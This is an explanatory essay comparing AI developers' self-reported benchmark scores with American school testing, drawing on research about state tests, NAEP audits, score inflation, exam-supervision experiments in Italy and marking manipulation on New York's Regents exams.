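# AI developers grading their own models, compared with schools reporting their own test results

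## Who chooses, runs, marks and publishes the test in schools and in AI?

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a new AI model, it usually publishes the model's test scores, such as the percentage of mathematics problems or programming tasks it got right. Usually the company chose those tests and ran them itself. Customers, journalists and governments then judge the model, and to some extent the company, by the scores. American public schools have had a milder version of this arrangement for decades. Parents and politicians judge schools, and the states responsible for them, by test results that the schools and states help to produce.

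An interest in good results can bias them at several points, even if nobody cheats, so it helps to consider each part of the process separately. Testing involves seven tasks: choosing the test, writing the questions, deciding who sits them, supervising the session, marking the answers, setting the cut score (the mark at which a result counts as a pass or as "proficient") and deciding what to publish. A single body could do all of them, or the work could be split among as many as seven.

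### The state test

A state test is the yearly test that a US state sets for its public schools and uses to hold them to account. Cognia's *OSTP Spring 2026 DTC Training* (2026), a slide deck for the people who coordinate testing in Oklahoma's school districts, lists what federal law requires: English and mathematics tests every year in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in grades 9 to 12, and science tests once in each of three grade spans. The state chooses the test and tends to buy it from a contractor. Oklahoma hires Cognia, a testing firm, for grades 3 to 8, and ACT, the company behind a well-known college entrance exam, for English and mathematics in grade 11.

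Schools do not set or mark the state test, although teachers set and mark their own quizzes. Federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require a state to use the same tests for all its pupils, with a few listed exceptions. Under one exception, a change described in the Federal Register (2016), a state may let its districts substitute a nationally recognised high school test for the state's own.

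The school does control the preparation and, usually, the room. Its teachers have months with the pupils beforehand and know that the test is coming. According to Cognia, Oklahoma calls for certified employees of the district or of the place of instruction to give the test, and a checklist from the Alaska Department of Education and Early Development allows only trained school district employees to take part. These rules are presumably meant to keep untrained strangers away from the test papers, but they also leave the session to people whose own schools will be graded on the results.

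The state also has a conflict of interest, and a larger one, because it sets both the test and the cut score, and voters judge its school policy by the share of pupils who pass. In Virginia, a committee of subject experts recommends cut scores and the state board decides, according to the Virginia Department of Education's *Raising Expectations in Virginia K-12 Education*. Indiana's process is similar. In *ILEARN Through-Year Assessment Standard Setting and Recommended Cut Scores*, Schemel (2026) asked the state board, on behalf of the state's education department, to approve new cut scores for a test that two state laws had required the department to rebuild.

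Illinois is an example of how changing cut scores affects published results. *Illinois lowers state test proficiency cut scores in math, English language arts* (Vevea, 2025) reported that the state board voted unanimously in August 2025 to lower the cut scores in those two subjects and raise the one in science. That October, the state announced that 52% of pupils were proficient in English and 38% in mathematics, up from 39.4% and 27.9% the year before under the old cut scores. According to *More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show* (Chalkbeat, 2025), the state published no figures that applied the same cut scores to both years. The state superintendent, Tony Sanders, said the rates would have risen anyway but could not tell reporters by how much. Such a comparison was possible, since Chicago's school district applied the new cut scores to three years of its own results.

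Sanders gave a serious reason for the new marks: many pupils who scored at the old cut, he said, could have gone straight into college courses and earned a C or better. If so, the old bar labelled capable pupils as failures. The state also raised the bar in science at the same meeting, which it would not have done if it only wanted to look good. Still, nobody outside can say how much of the 12.6-point rise in English came from the pupils' performance and how much from the board's new marks. Virginia, which also had the power to set its own marks, tied them to a national test that the state does not control. Its Department of Education announced that the new marks were the statistical equivalent of "proficient" on that test.

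### The National Assessment of Educational Progress

That test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. It began in 1969, and its 1990 tests were the first to produce results for individual states. Rothman (1991), in *States Take Stock of Math Programs in Wake of NAEP Results*, reported that about 2,500 eighth-graders had taken the mathematics test in each of 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Daniel Koretz, a social scientist then at the RAND Corporation, told Rothman that NAEP gave a solid reading of how bad things were, whereas teaching to the test made this hard to know from other tests.

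NAEP splits the seven decisions among several bodies, largely by statute. *Organization and Governance*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), describes the main division of roles. NCES, a statistical agency inside the US Department of Education, develops the test, runs it and reports the results. A separate National Assessment Governing Board, whose members the Secretary of Education appoints, sets the schedule, the frameworks that say what the test covers, and the achievement levels, which are NAEP's cut scores. The board also has the final say on every test question, according to its *Governing Board Legislative Roles and Responsibilities* (2024). The achievement levels have carried an official "trial" label since the early 1990s. To remove it, the head of NCES must determine, after an independent evaluation, that the levels are reasonable, valid and informative.

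Contractors do most of the work on NAEP. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Budget Workshop* (2022), ETS, a large testing organisation, writes the questions and marking guides, and the research firm Westat draws the samples and gives the test. Under a newer five-year contract, ETS still writes the questions and marking guides. An older slide, the Board's *Contractors*, lists a third company, Pearson, as marking the answers and training the markers.

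The school does very little. Visiting field staff handle everything on the day, as the National Center for Education Statistics' *How NAEP Is Administered* explains, while someone at the school agrees the date, supplies the list of eligible pupils and finds a room. The session takes about two hours. Teachers need not prepare pupils for it, according to the Center's *NAEP 2026 Facts for Teachers*, and no pupil, classroom or school gets a result, so a head teacher has no school score to push up.

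*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) lists ten contrasts between state tests and NAEP for the years 2009 to 2024, most of which follow from a difference of purpose. States test to hold schools to account and to report on each child, while NAEP monitors whole populations. The stakes for schools are therefore higher on the state test, and in some places teachers and pupils face consequences too, whereas a state or large city risks only public embarrassment on NAEP. State tests reach roughly 95 to 99% of pupils every year. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, grade and subject, normally every second year. States report results for the state, district, school and pupil, but NAEP reports nothing below the level of states and large urban districts.

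State tests and NAEP also differ in design. Most state tests use largely fixed forms, so pupils answer much the same questions. NAEP uses matrix sampling, in which each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions and statisticians estimate how the whole group would have done. This makes drilling harder, since no pupil sees the whole test. State tests follow the state's own content standards, while NAEP follows frameworks that its board draws up by consensus. States test English and mathematics in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, whereas NAEP's state-level results in those years covered only reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. The board has since decided to add state results for grade 12 and for eighth-grade science, according to City Journal's *The Nation’s Report Card Just Got More Informative*.

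NAEP results are comparable across years, states and large districts. State results are not comparable between states, and they are comparable across years only until the state changes its test or its cut scores, as Illinois did. Such changes are common. Reardon and colleagues checked each state, grade and subject from one NAEP round to the next, and found that the state's scale stayed the same in 909 of 1,428 cases, or 64%. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states were adopting new tests, the share fell to 17%.

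### High stakes and score inflation

A test has high stakes when someone gains or loses by the result. A state test that can mark a school as failing has high stakes for the school's staff, while NAEP has low stakes for them. States often set high stakes deliberately, because they want schools to improve and need them to care about the score. But a school can also raise its score without its pupils learning more of the subject.

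Suppose a state test asks every spring for the area of a rectangle and never for the area of a triangle. Teachers notice and spend less time on triangles. Scores go up, but pupils understand geometry no better. This is score inflation, in which scores rise more than what the test is meant to measure, and here it happened without anyone cheating. However, a gap between two tests does not prove inflation. Reardon and colleagues found that state-test gains exceeded NAEP gains by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among test-takers), but they note that a closer match between the state's test and its curriculum could also produce such a gap.

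An AI model's score can be inflated in a similar way. A model learns from a huge amount of text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model can answer those questions correctly without being able to solve new problems of the same type.

### A model and its developer's own report

The usual test of an AI model is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and the score is the share a model gets right. Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which questions a model answered. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 0.994 on a benchmark called MATH to one portion of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

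A benchmark supplies the questions, and the harness supplies everything else needed to test a model on them: the software, the prompt instructions, the tools the model may use and the computing budget. One harness gives a model a single attempt at a programming task and doesn't let it run its code. Another lets it run the code, read the error messages and try again twenty times. The same model will probably score higher with the second harness, much as a pupil does better with a calculator and an extra hour.

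Developers publish the results in a model card, a document released with a model that describes its purpose, performance and limits. Some companies call the longer version a system card. A first-party evaluation is a test of a model run or reported by the company that built it, such as a benchmark that OpenAI runs on its own model and reports in the model card. If a university group runs the same benchmark on that model, it is a third-party evaluation.

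Set beside the two school tests, a release that rests on first-party evaluation looks like this:

| Decision | US state test | NAEP | Model with its developer's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test | The state, within federal rules on grades and subjects | The Governing Board, within a mandate from Congress | The developer |
| Who writes the questions | Usually a contractor working for the state | ETS; the board has the final say | Often outside researchers, sometimes the developer |
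| Who sits it | Nearly every pupil in the tested grades | A sample that a contractor draws | The version of the model that the developer enters |
| Who supervises | Usually staff of the school or district | Visiting field staff | The developer, with a harness of its choice |
| Who marks | Usually the state's contractor | A contractor | The developer, often with automatic scoring |
| Where the cut score lies | The state board | The Governing Board | Often no pass mark; the developer, where its own safety policy sets a threshold |
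| What the public sees | The state reports down to school level, and to families on their own child | NCES reports on the nation, states and large districts | The developer decides |

Apart from teaching, the school has real power over only one of the seven decisions in the table. The state has power over most of them, but it shares the work with its districts and must follow federal rules. A developer can make all seven decisions, and it also built and trained the model being tested, so it combines the roles of teacher, school and state. It can give up some of this power, for example by reporting a score on a university's benchmark, where someone else wrote the questions. Even then, the developer chooses the harness and picks the benchmark from among hundreds.

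It is harder to establish how often developers are the only source for a score. In a database of about 102,000 published results, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party, but that party was often not the developer. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairings on agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out tasks in many steps, and for 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The database draws heavily on public leaderboards, each of which may cover many models, so it is a poor guide to the scores published when a model launches.

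For 180 pairings, the database held both a developer's result and an outsider's. On average, the outsiders had supplied only 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of an answer and the setting that controls how random the answer is. The developers had supplied 0.0%. Some of the missing details may be in company documents that never reached the database, but a reader who doubts a score cannot rerun the test from the published entry alone.

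## What happened when school systems controlled their own tests?

In the 1980s many American school districts had almost as much control over their tests as AI developers have now. A district could buy a standardised test from a commercial publisher, have its own teachers give it, reuse the questions for years and announce the results. Phelps recounts in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010) that administrators could read the questions in advance, show them to teachers, allow pupils extra time and mark the papers themselves.

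How much this freedom distorted the scores depends on the decision involved. The evidence on supervision and marking is good, because an Italian agency assigned outside examiners at random and New York changed its marking rules abruptly. The evidence on the choice of test is much weaker, although the best-known scandal involved that choice.

### Choosing the test

John Jacob Cannell, a family doctor in West Virginia, became interested in school test scores through some of his teenage patients. A psychologist's tests showed that they read years below grade level, but their schools told him they had scored well. *How Public Educators Cheat on Standardized Achievement Tests* (Cannell, 1989) describes how he called a test publisher, posing as the superintendent of a poor rural district in Virginia. A saleswoman implied that the district would score above average if it bought one of the company's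 older tests. She also suggested that its scores would rise every year as long as it kept the same test, though she had no way of knowing whether its schools were improving.

Cannell then wrote to the education departments of all 50 states, and all eventually replied. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) reported that 32 states tested elementary pupils statewide, and that all 32 scored above the "national norm". Twenty-six used one of six commercial tests, and the other six used their own tests, statistically linked to a commercial one. In the remaining 18 states, the districts ran their own testing, so he telephoned the largest districts. In each of those states, most of the districts he surveyed said they were above the national average. Altogether, 2,857 of the 3,503 districts he had results for (82%) were above the norm.

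The often-quoted figure of 90% was Cannell's extrapolation. His district results came mostly from southern states, and he reasoned that richer northern states would do even better. He checked this in Michigan, which was close to the national average on most measures, and found that 35 of 40 districts were above the norm. That is compatible with 90%, but it is only one state. The claim about all 50 states also allowed exceptions in single subjects. In his table, Hawaii's third-graders are at the 42nd percentile in reading and the 75th in mathematics.

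Every state could be above the norm because the norm came from pupils tested years earlier. A publisher gave each new test to a sample of pupils, the norm group, and set the 50th percentile at the middle of their scores. Schools then compared their own pupils with this group for years. West Virginia had the lowest third-grade mathematics scores of any state that gave the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, one of the six tests, statewide. It could still report that its third-graders were at the 54th percentile, because they were compared with pupils who took the test in 1981.

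The publishers argued that children across the country had improved since 1981, so comparison with an old norm made everyone's scores look better. Cannell doubted that this was enough to explain the results. One publisher normed the sixth edition of its Metropolitan Achievement Test in 1984–85, and schools first used it in 1985–86. Arkansas and Oklahoma, which ranked low on most other measures of schooling, scored in the low 60s that first year, too soon after the norming for much real improvement. Cannell thought the norm groups were weak from the start because they took the test without preparation and included special education pupils, whom schools usually left out of later testing.

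Cannell blamed the steady yearly rise in scores on reused questions. Many districts kept a test for a decade or more, and curriculum supervisors learned its questions well enough to build lessons around them. In 1986 Washington, D.C. replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills with a five-year-old one, and its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. Pupils can't have lost that much knowledge between two tests, so familiarity with the old questions probably explains some of the fall. However, the new edition also had a newer norm group, which may have been harder to beat, and Cannell's figure does not separate the two effects.

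Scores did not always fall when a state changed tests. West Virginia switched editions in 1984 without a significant drop, and Arkansas's scores rose when it changed publisher. Cannell argued that publishers had made the newer tests easier, and he had compared the reading difficulty of a few old and new passages to support this. With this explanation, his theory fits either result, because he could attribute a fall to teachers having taught the old questions and the absence of a fall to an easier new test. The explanation would need a proper comparison of difficulty to be credible, and Cannell himself said that testing experts should make one.

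Cannell's most useful evidence comes from three states that made it hard to teach the test questions. California and Maine gave pupils in the same grade many different forms of the test (36 in California). Wisconsin tested only a sample of pupils, in different schools each year. Cannell wrote that these were the only statewide programmes to report no improvement in elementary scores the previous year. *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987) reports a weaker finding, that scores rose slightly each year in four states, these three and Utah.

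All of these states still scored above the norm. Rotating the questions may therefore have slowed the yearly rise without lowering the high starting level, which would make sense if reusing questions caused the rise and the norms caused the high starting level. But the evidence is weak because it comes from only three or four states, which chose their own methods.

### The dispute over Cannell's findings

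The publishers rejected nearly all of this. H.D. Hoover, who directed the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, told Rothman that his norms came from a representative sample as good as NAEP's. Paul Williams of CTB/McGraw-Hill, which published two of the six tests, said that pupils really had improved since the company set its norms. Ramsay Selden, of the association of state school chiefs, said that NAEP and college admissions tests confirmed the improvement. Cannell used the same sort of evidence to argue the opposite, pointing out that average college admissions scores were lower in 1986 than in 1972, and that NAEP's reading results for nine-year-olds had levelled off after 1980 and then fallen steeply in 1986. NAEP's administrators found that fall so hard to believe that they labelled it an anomaly and put off comparisons until the 1988 test. On college admissions, Selden and Cannell were partly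 talking about different periods, since Selden meant the past few years.

Officials also had a reasonable objection to Cannell's remedy of calculating new norms every year. A South Carolina testing official told Rothman that yearly norms would hide any progress, because the average pupil would always be at the 50th percentile. This is true of percentiles alone. In response, Cannell proposed publishing two figures, one comparing pupils with current test-takers and one on a fixed scale, as the college entrance tests did.

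The test publishers could have settled much of the argument, since they had the norming data and presumably knew a good deal about their customers' results. But Cannell wrote that none of them would give him what he needed for a proper analysis, and that McGraw-Hill threatened legal action. School officials could also hold back results. According to Phelps, state officials could at one time see the scores before deciding whether to issue a press release.

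Others confirmed the basic pattern. Rothman (1988), in *Study of Southern Students' Test Scores Raises Doubts*, reported a check by the Southern Regional Education Board, an organisation of 15 states, which found over 90% of Southern students' scores at or above national averages. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges* mentions a follow-up, sponsored by the US Department of Education in 1988, that largely confirmed Cannell's claims. Testing researchers also studied the question, including Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*. According to Phelps, most researchers agreed that the effect was real but disagreed with Cannell about the reasons. Linn wrote in 2000 that most of the causes were less sinister than those Cannell emphasised.

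By his second survey, in 1989, Cannell was emphasising cheating. That survey found 48 states above the norm, along with 83% of 5,143 elementary districts and 73% of 4,501 secondary districts, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two exceptions, Louisiana and Arizona, had recently started using new tests, which fits his argument about familiar questions. After his first survey, teachers had written to him, and some admitted cheating and said that administrators encouraged it. The letters show that cheating happened but not how common it was, because teachers with something to confess or complain about were more likely to write.

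Phelps wants to make cheating central to the explanation again, and attributes the inflated scores to lax security, whatever the stakes. Many education researchers cite Cannell as proof that high stakes inflate scores, but Phelps objects that nearly all of Cannell's tests had low stakes in the modern sense. With one exception, in Texas, no pupil failed to graduate and no teacher lost a job because of them. Superintendents simply liked good publicity, and they controlled the tests.

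He tried to show this with Cannell's data. For each state, he calculated how many points its average score was above the 50th percentile, then subtracted its lead over the nation on NAEP to allow for states whose pupils really were strong. Wisconsin, for example, was 20.3 points above the norm on the commercial test and 14 above the nation on NAEP, which left 6.3 points of apparent inflation. Apparent inflation averaged 10.6 points in states with lax test security, 9.7 in those with moderate security and 8.9 in those with tight security. It averaged 9.3 points in states that rotated their questions and 10.0 in states that did not.

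Cannell's data can't really decide the matter. These differences are tiny, and the security comparison covers only 23 states. The same calculation gives 11.4 points for states that had some high-stakes testing and 8.2 for states that had none. As Phelps notes, that gap is not statistically significant, but it is larger than the security gap he relies on, and it favors the theory he is attacking. The high-stakes states also tended to have tighter security, which is another problem for his argument.

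This weakens Phelps's statistics more than his argument about low stakes. If the commercial tests carried no formal consequences and their scores were still inflated, then inflation doesn't require such consequences, and a district's wish to look good is enough. He also cites a review of 21 studies of coaching for the SAT, a college admissions test, which found that coaching raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal part and 0.16 on the mathematics part. But SAT coaches don't see the questions beforehand, whereas teachers in Washington had seventeen years to learn the ones on their test. If anything, the small SAT effects support Cannell's advice to keep questions secret and never use them twice.

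According to Phelps, after the reports it became more common for states to run the important tests and less common for districts to do so, and security tightened in most cases. The testing profession's rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, grew to 264 standards by its 1999 edition, which added rules on conflicts of interest.

### Deciding who sits the test

A school can raise its average without teaching pupils anything more by keeping weak pupils away from the test. In an imaginary class of 25 with an average score of 60, if the five weakest pupils average 30 and stay at home, the average of the other 20 is 67.5. Cannell suspected something similar, complaining that publishers included special education pupils in the norm group and schools then left them out. This can't fully explain his results, because Delaware included its special education pupils and all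 of its districts were still above the norm.

Later accountability systems gave schools more reason to be selective about which pupils they tested. Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco (2012), in *When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play*, list five studies on whether schools removed weaker pupils from the tested group by reclassifying them as disabled, holding them back a grade, or suspending them for bad behaviour around the time of the test. Two of the five, Figlio and Getzler (2006) and Cullen and Reback (2006), concern American schools under test-based accountability, and later researchers cite them as evidence that some schools manipulated who took the test.

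Bertoni and colleagues were unusually well placed to look for exclusion in Italy because examiners were sent to randomly chosen classes. If schools told weak pupils to stay at home when no examiner was present, absences should have been higher in those classes. The differences were minimal, and the characteristics of the tested pupils showed no strong sign of selection either. But Italian schools faced no formal penalty for low scores, so the result is weak evidence of what an American school does when its rating is at risk.

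### Supervising the session

The main purpose of the Italian study was to find out how an outside examiner affects scores. In 2009–10 the national testing institute, INVALSI, tested all pupils in the second and fifth grades in Italian and mathematics. It picked schools at random within each region, with larger schools more likely to be picked, and then picked one or two classes in each. An external examiner sat in these classes during the test, copied the pupils' answers onto the official answer sheets and sent them to INVALSI. In all other classes, the supervisor was a teacher from the same school who taught neither the class nor the subject being tested, but the class's own teacher helped to report the answers.

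Because examiners were assigned at random, the classes with and without them should have been about equally good at mathematics. But in fifth-grade mathematics, the share of correct answers was 3.59 percentage points lower in classes with an examiner than in schools that no examiner visited, a drop of 5.5% relative to the average score in those schools. In the second grade, the effect reached 5.4 points, or 8.6%. The published version of the paper, *When the cat is near, the mice won't play* (2013), reports almost the same range, 5.5 to 8.5%.

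The examiner also affected classes he or she never entered. Of the 3.59 points, 2.79 are the difference between examined and unexamined classes in the same school. The other 0.81 is the difference between unexamined classes in schools that had an examiner and classes in schools that had none. Teachers may have feared that the examiner would come into their classes too. Or they may have cared how their class compared with the one next door, and had less reason to inflate their own class's scores once the examiner had prevented inflation there. In either case, an audit that compares two classes in the same school will understate the problem.

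Young children might do worse simply because a stranger is in the room, so Bertoni and colleagues looked at a questionnaire in which fifth-graders said how they had felt during the test. Pupils with an examiner reported no more anxiety than the others, and there was some sign that they were calmer.

The answers themselves also looked like the product of cheating. If a teacher gives out the solutions, or children copy from each other, then the answers in a class become more alike. The researchers measured this for each question with an index that INVALSI had used:

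H = (1 − Σs²) / (1 − 1/A)

Here A is the number of possible answers and s is the share of the class that chose each one. H is 0 if every pupil picks the same answer and 1 if the class splits evenly over all the answers. A class that splits evenly between two of four answers scores about 0.67. Classes with an examiner had more varied answers on average, and the effect was stronger in the south of the country. In the south, scores within a class were also more spread out with an examiner present, and the weakest quarter of fifth-graders, whom a helpful teacher would be most likely to help, lost the most, about 13.7% of their mathematics score.

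Still, "cheating" may not describe all of the manipulation. The examiner replaced the school's teacher both as supervisor and as the person who copied out the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which role mattered more. A later study by Angrist, Battistin and Vuri (2017) attributes some of the manipulation in southern Italy to teachers who took shortcuts when they transcribed the answer sheets. Those teachers would have been lazy rather than trying to look good, but the scores would be just as wrong.

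The test had no formal stakes for teachers' pay, schools' budgets or pupils' progress. However, the government then in office had said that results should count in judging teachers, and school heads could see their results privately before deciding whether to publish them. This resembles Phelps's account of American superintendents in the 1980s, and here the evidence comes from an experiment.

The size of the effect also varied by region. Having an examiner present lowered fifth-grade mathematics scores by 8.9% in the south and 2.6% in the north. Unsupervised scores therefore made the south look better, relative to the north, than it was. Subtracting a standard 5% from every school's result would not correct the comparison.

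### Setting the cut score

A state board can raise its pass rate by lowering the cut score. The National Center for Education Statistics compares states' cut scores by placing each one on the NAEP scale.

Suppose 60% of a state's fourth-graders reach "proficient" on the state's reading test. Statisticians find the NAEP score that 60% of the state's fourth-graders reached and treat it as the NAEP equivalent of the state's cut score. If the same calculation puts a neighbouring state's cut score 20 points higher, then the neighbour has a harder standard, and its lower pass rate may not mean that its schools are worse.

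In 2025, Illinois lowered its passing mark in English from about the 61st percentile of the state's own pupils to about the 48th. These percentiles come from the pass rates, which were 39.4% under the old mark and 52% under the new one. If the pupils' NAEP results had stayed the same, the mark's NAEP equivalent would also have fallen by about 13 percentile points. A real calculation would treat each grade separately. Virginia based its new marks on the same kind of matching in reverse, from NAEP's "proficient" level to a score on the state's own test.

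The method has a weakness, because it depends on the share of pupils who pass. If teachers drill their classes for the state test, more pupils will pass it while NAEP results stay the same. The calculation will then show a lower standard, even though the board never changed the cut score. So a fall in a state's NAEP equivalent can mean either that the board made the test easier to pass or that scores became inflated, and one has to look at the board's decisions to tell which.

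### Marking the answers

Markers are also tempted to be generous near a cut score, because a lenient reading of one essay can pass a pupil who would otherwise fail by one point. New York State has run high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, since 1878. In the early 2000s, pupils needed at least 55 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for the most basic diploma, and 65 for the more prestigious Regents Diploma. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers.

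If the markers ignored these thresholds, the number of pupils with each score should change smoothly from 60 to 70. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined about 1.63 million core exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out scores near 55 and 65, and compared the actual numbers with the curve. There were too few exams just below each threshold and too many at or just above it. The shortage and the surplus were similar in size, as expected if teachers had moved exams from one side to the other, so the researchers averaged the two to estimate how many had moved.

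They estimated that teachers had raised 5.7% of all exams over a cut score, and 43.9% of the exams close enough for a small change to matter. The practice was also widespread. The share of near-miss exams raised was about 24% in a school at the 10th percentile and about 56% in one at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a share close to zero.

Pupils could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into final scores. The pattern also matched each subject's marking rules. In mathematics and science, a teacher could usually find the exact number of points needed, and the surplus scores were at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one extra essay point typically added four points to the final score and could turn a 63 into a 67, and the surplus extended a few points past the cut score.

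Some of this might have been honest correction. State rules required a second marking of mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, and a second reader will sometimes find a point the first missed. But a fair second reader would find mistakes in both directions, and would not keep stopping at exactly the passing score. Dee and colleagues also looked at the tests that the city's pupils took in grades 3 to 8. Those tests had important cut scores too, but the state marked them centrally, and the distribution of scores was smooth around the cut.

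The state then changed the rules in two steps. In 2011 it told schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short, and manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at a small number of central sites, which eliminated the rest. The markers were still teachers judging essays, but they no longer marked papers from their own school. Because the ban came first, one can't tell how much central marking would have achieved alone.

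It is tempting to assume that schools were protecting their ratings. Dee and colleagues tested this in several ways, by comparing how often teachers raised near-miss exams when the pressure on them was greater or smaller:

| Source of pressure | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and city accountability systems | 42.4% (2008–2010, with both in force) | 60.0% (2001–2002, before either) |
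| Federal progress target in the previous year | 44.1% (schools that missed it) | 43.8% (schools that met it) |
| City grade in the previous year | 43.4% (D or F) | 42.1% (A or B) |
| Experiment that tied staff bonuses to Regents results | 41.3% (schools with the bonus) | 44.2% (schools without it) |

None of these comparisons shows noticeably more manipulation under pressure. The last is the most convincing because schools were chosen at random to be eligible for a bonus of up to $3,000 per staff member. The habits of particular groups of teachers seem to have mattered more. A department's rate of manipulation tended to persist from one three-year period to the next if the same teachers stayed, but hardly persisted at all if they had all left. The researchers concluded that kindness was an important motive, because teachers did not want pupils they knew to miss a diploma by a point or two.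 Teachers were somewhat less likely to raise the scores of pupils with poor behaviour records.

By comparing pupils before and after the reforms, Dee and colleagues estimated that having a score raised made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school but about 10 points less likely to take advanced coursework. Fewer took advanced coursework probably because some moved on without the basics they would have learned by repeating the course.

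Teachers were raising scores before the accountability systems existed, and they went on doing so in schools with nothing to gain. This suggests that ratings and bonuses did not cause the manipulation, and that lowering the stakes for schools would probably not have fixed it. Teachers stopped when the state gave the papers to somebody else to grade.

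## How does NAEP check a state's own scores, and how well?

New York's outside markers stopped generous marking, but they couldn't have stopped a teacher from spending the spring drilling last year's questions. Her pupils do give more correct answers, even if they haven't learned more of the subject. To check whether such gains reflect real learning, testing researchers use an audit test, which is a second, low-stakes test of the same subject that the teacher did not prepare her pupils for. The usual audit test for American states is NAEP.

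### Why NAEP is hard to coach for

A teacher would find it hard to raise her state's NAEP score. Her school is probably not in the sample. If it is, visiting staff will run the session, each of her pupils will see only part of the question pool, and her state's own standards will be an imperfect guide to the questions. She also has little reason to try, because NAEP produces no score for her school.

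The Texas state test of the 1990s, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), was much easier to prepare for than NAEP. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state marked the answers, published the questions and wrote new ones every year, but one year's test looked very much like the next. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores counted in teachers' and principals' appraisals. Some schools hired outside firms to help them prepare.

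NAEP was less independent then than it is now. In the state-level tests, unlike in the national sample, the trained outsiders who ran the sessions could be employees of the local school district.

The features that protect NAEP also limit its use as a check. It can show that a state's own scores are rising suspiciously fast, but not which schools are responsible. It also provides no data on fifth-graders or on years when it isn't given.

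### The calculation

The check itself is a subtraction:

gap = (S₂ − S₁) / SD(S) − (N₂ − N₁) / SD(N)

S₁ and S₂ are the state's average scores on its own test in an earlier and a later year, and N₁ and N₂ are its NAEP averages in the same two years. Dividing each gain by its test's standard deviation puts the two on a common scale. Suppose a state's average rises by 9 points on its own test, which has a standard deviation of 60, and by 2 points on NAEP, which has a standard deviation of 40. The gains are 0.15 and 0.05 standard deviations, so the gap is 0.10. For comparison, Klein and colleagues mention that third-graders in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 standard deviations better than those in large classes.

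Comparing pass rates can mislead even if both tests are sound. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.10 standard deviations, the pass rate rises from 50% to 54% on a test with its cut score in the middle of the curve, but only from 2.3% to 2.9% on a test with its cut score two standard deviations higher.

The subtraction assumes that both tests sample the same content. If a state teaches and tests more statistics, its pupils may make real progress that NAEP mostly doesn't measure. The gap would then come from the difference in content rather than from score inflation.

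### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, and its scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise was real learning. Klein and colleagues cite it among the studies that found score inflation. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues reported that teachers attributed the first gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Teachers can't measure how much each of these contributed, but they had no obvious reason to discredit their own results.

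Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose much more on the state test than on NAEP. On the state test, white pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations, and other racial or ethnic groups gained up to 0.49. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of colour 0.15.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Texas fourth-graders gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP, clearly more than the country as a whole, so something had improved. Klein and colleagues found that the gains on the state test were much larger still. But NAEP did not test mathematics in 1994 or 1998, so they had to compare state results from those years with NAEP results from 1992 and 1996. The mismatch in dates could explain part of the gap.

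The two tests also gave different results on whether Texas was closing the gap between racial groups, which officials claimed as one of the state's main achievements. On NAEP, white fourth-graders scored a full standard deviation above black fourth-graders in reading in 1998, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. On the state test, TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast. An easy test could explain some of the smaller, shrinking gap, since pupils who already answer nearly everything correctly have little room to improve while others catch up. But an easy test would also hold down the state's overall gains, so correcting for it would increase the difference between the gains on TAAS and NAEP.

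Klein and colleagues became interested in Texas after finding odd results from a few of its schools during a larger study of teaching practices and achievement. In 1997, a few weeks after the state test, they gave about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools three more tests: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers, and a science test with practical experiments. They then calculated the correlations between the results, first for individual pupils and then for school averages. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

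| Results compared | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| The two added science tests | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Added mathematics test and multiple-choice science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics test and added mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics test and state reading test | 0.81 | 0.85 |

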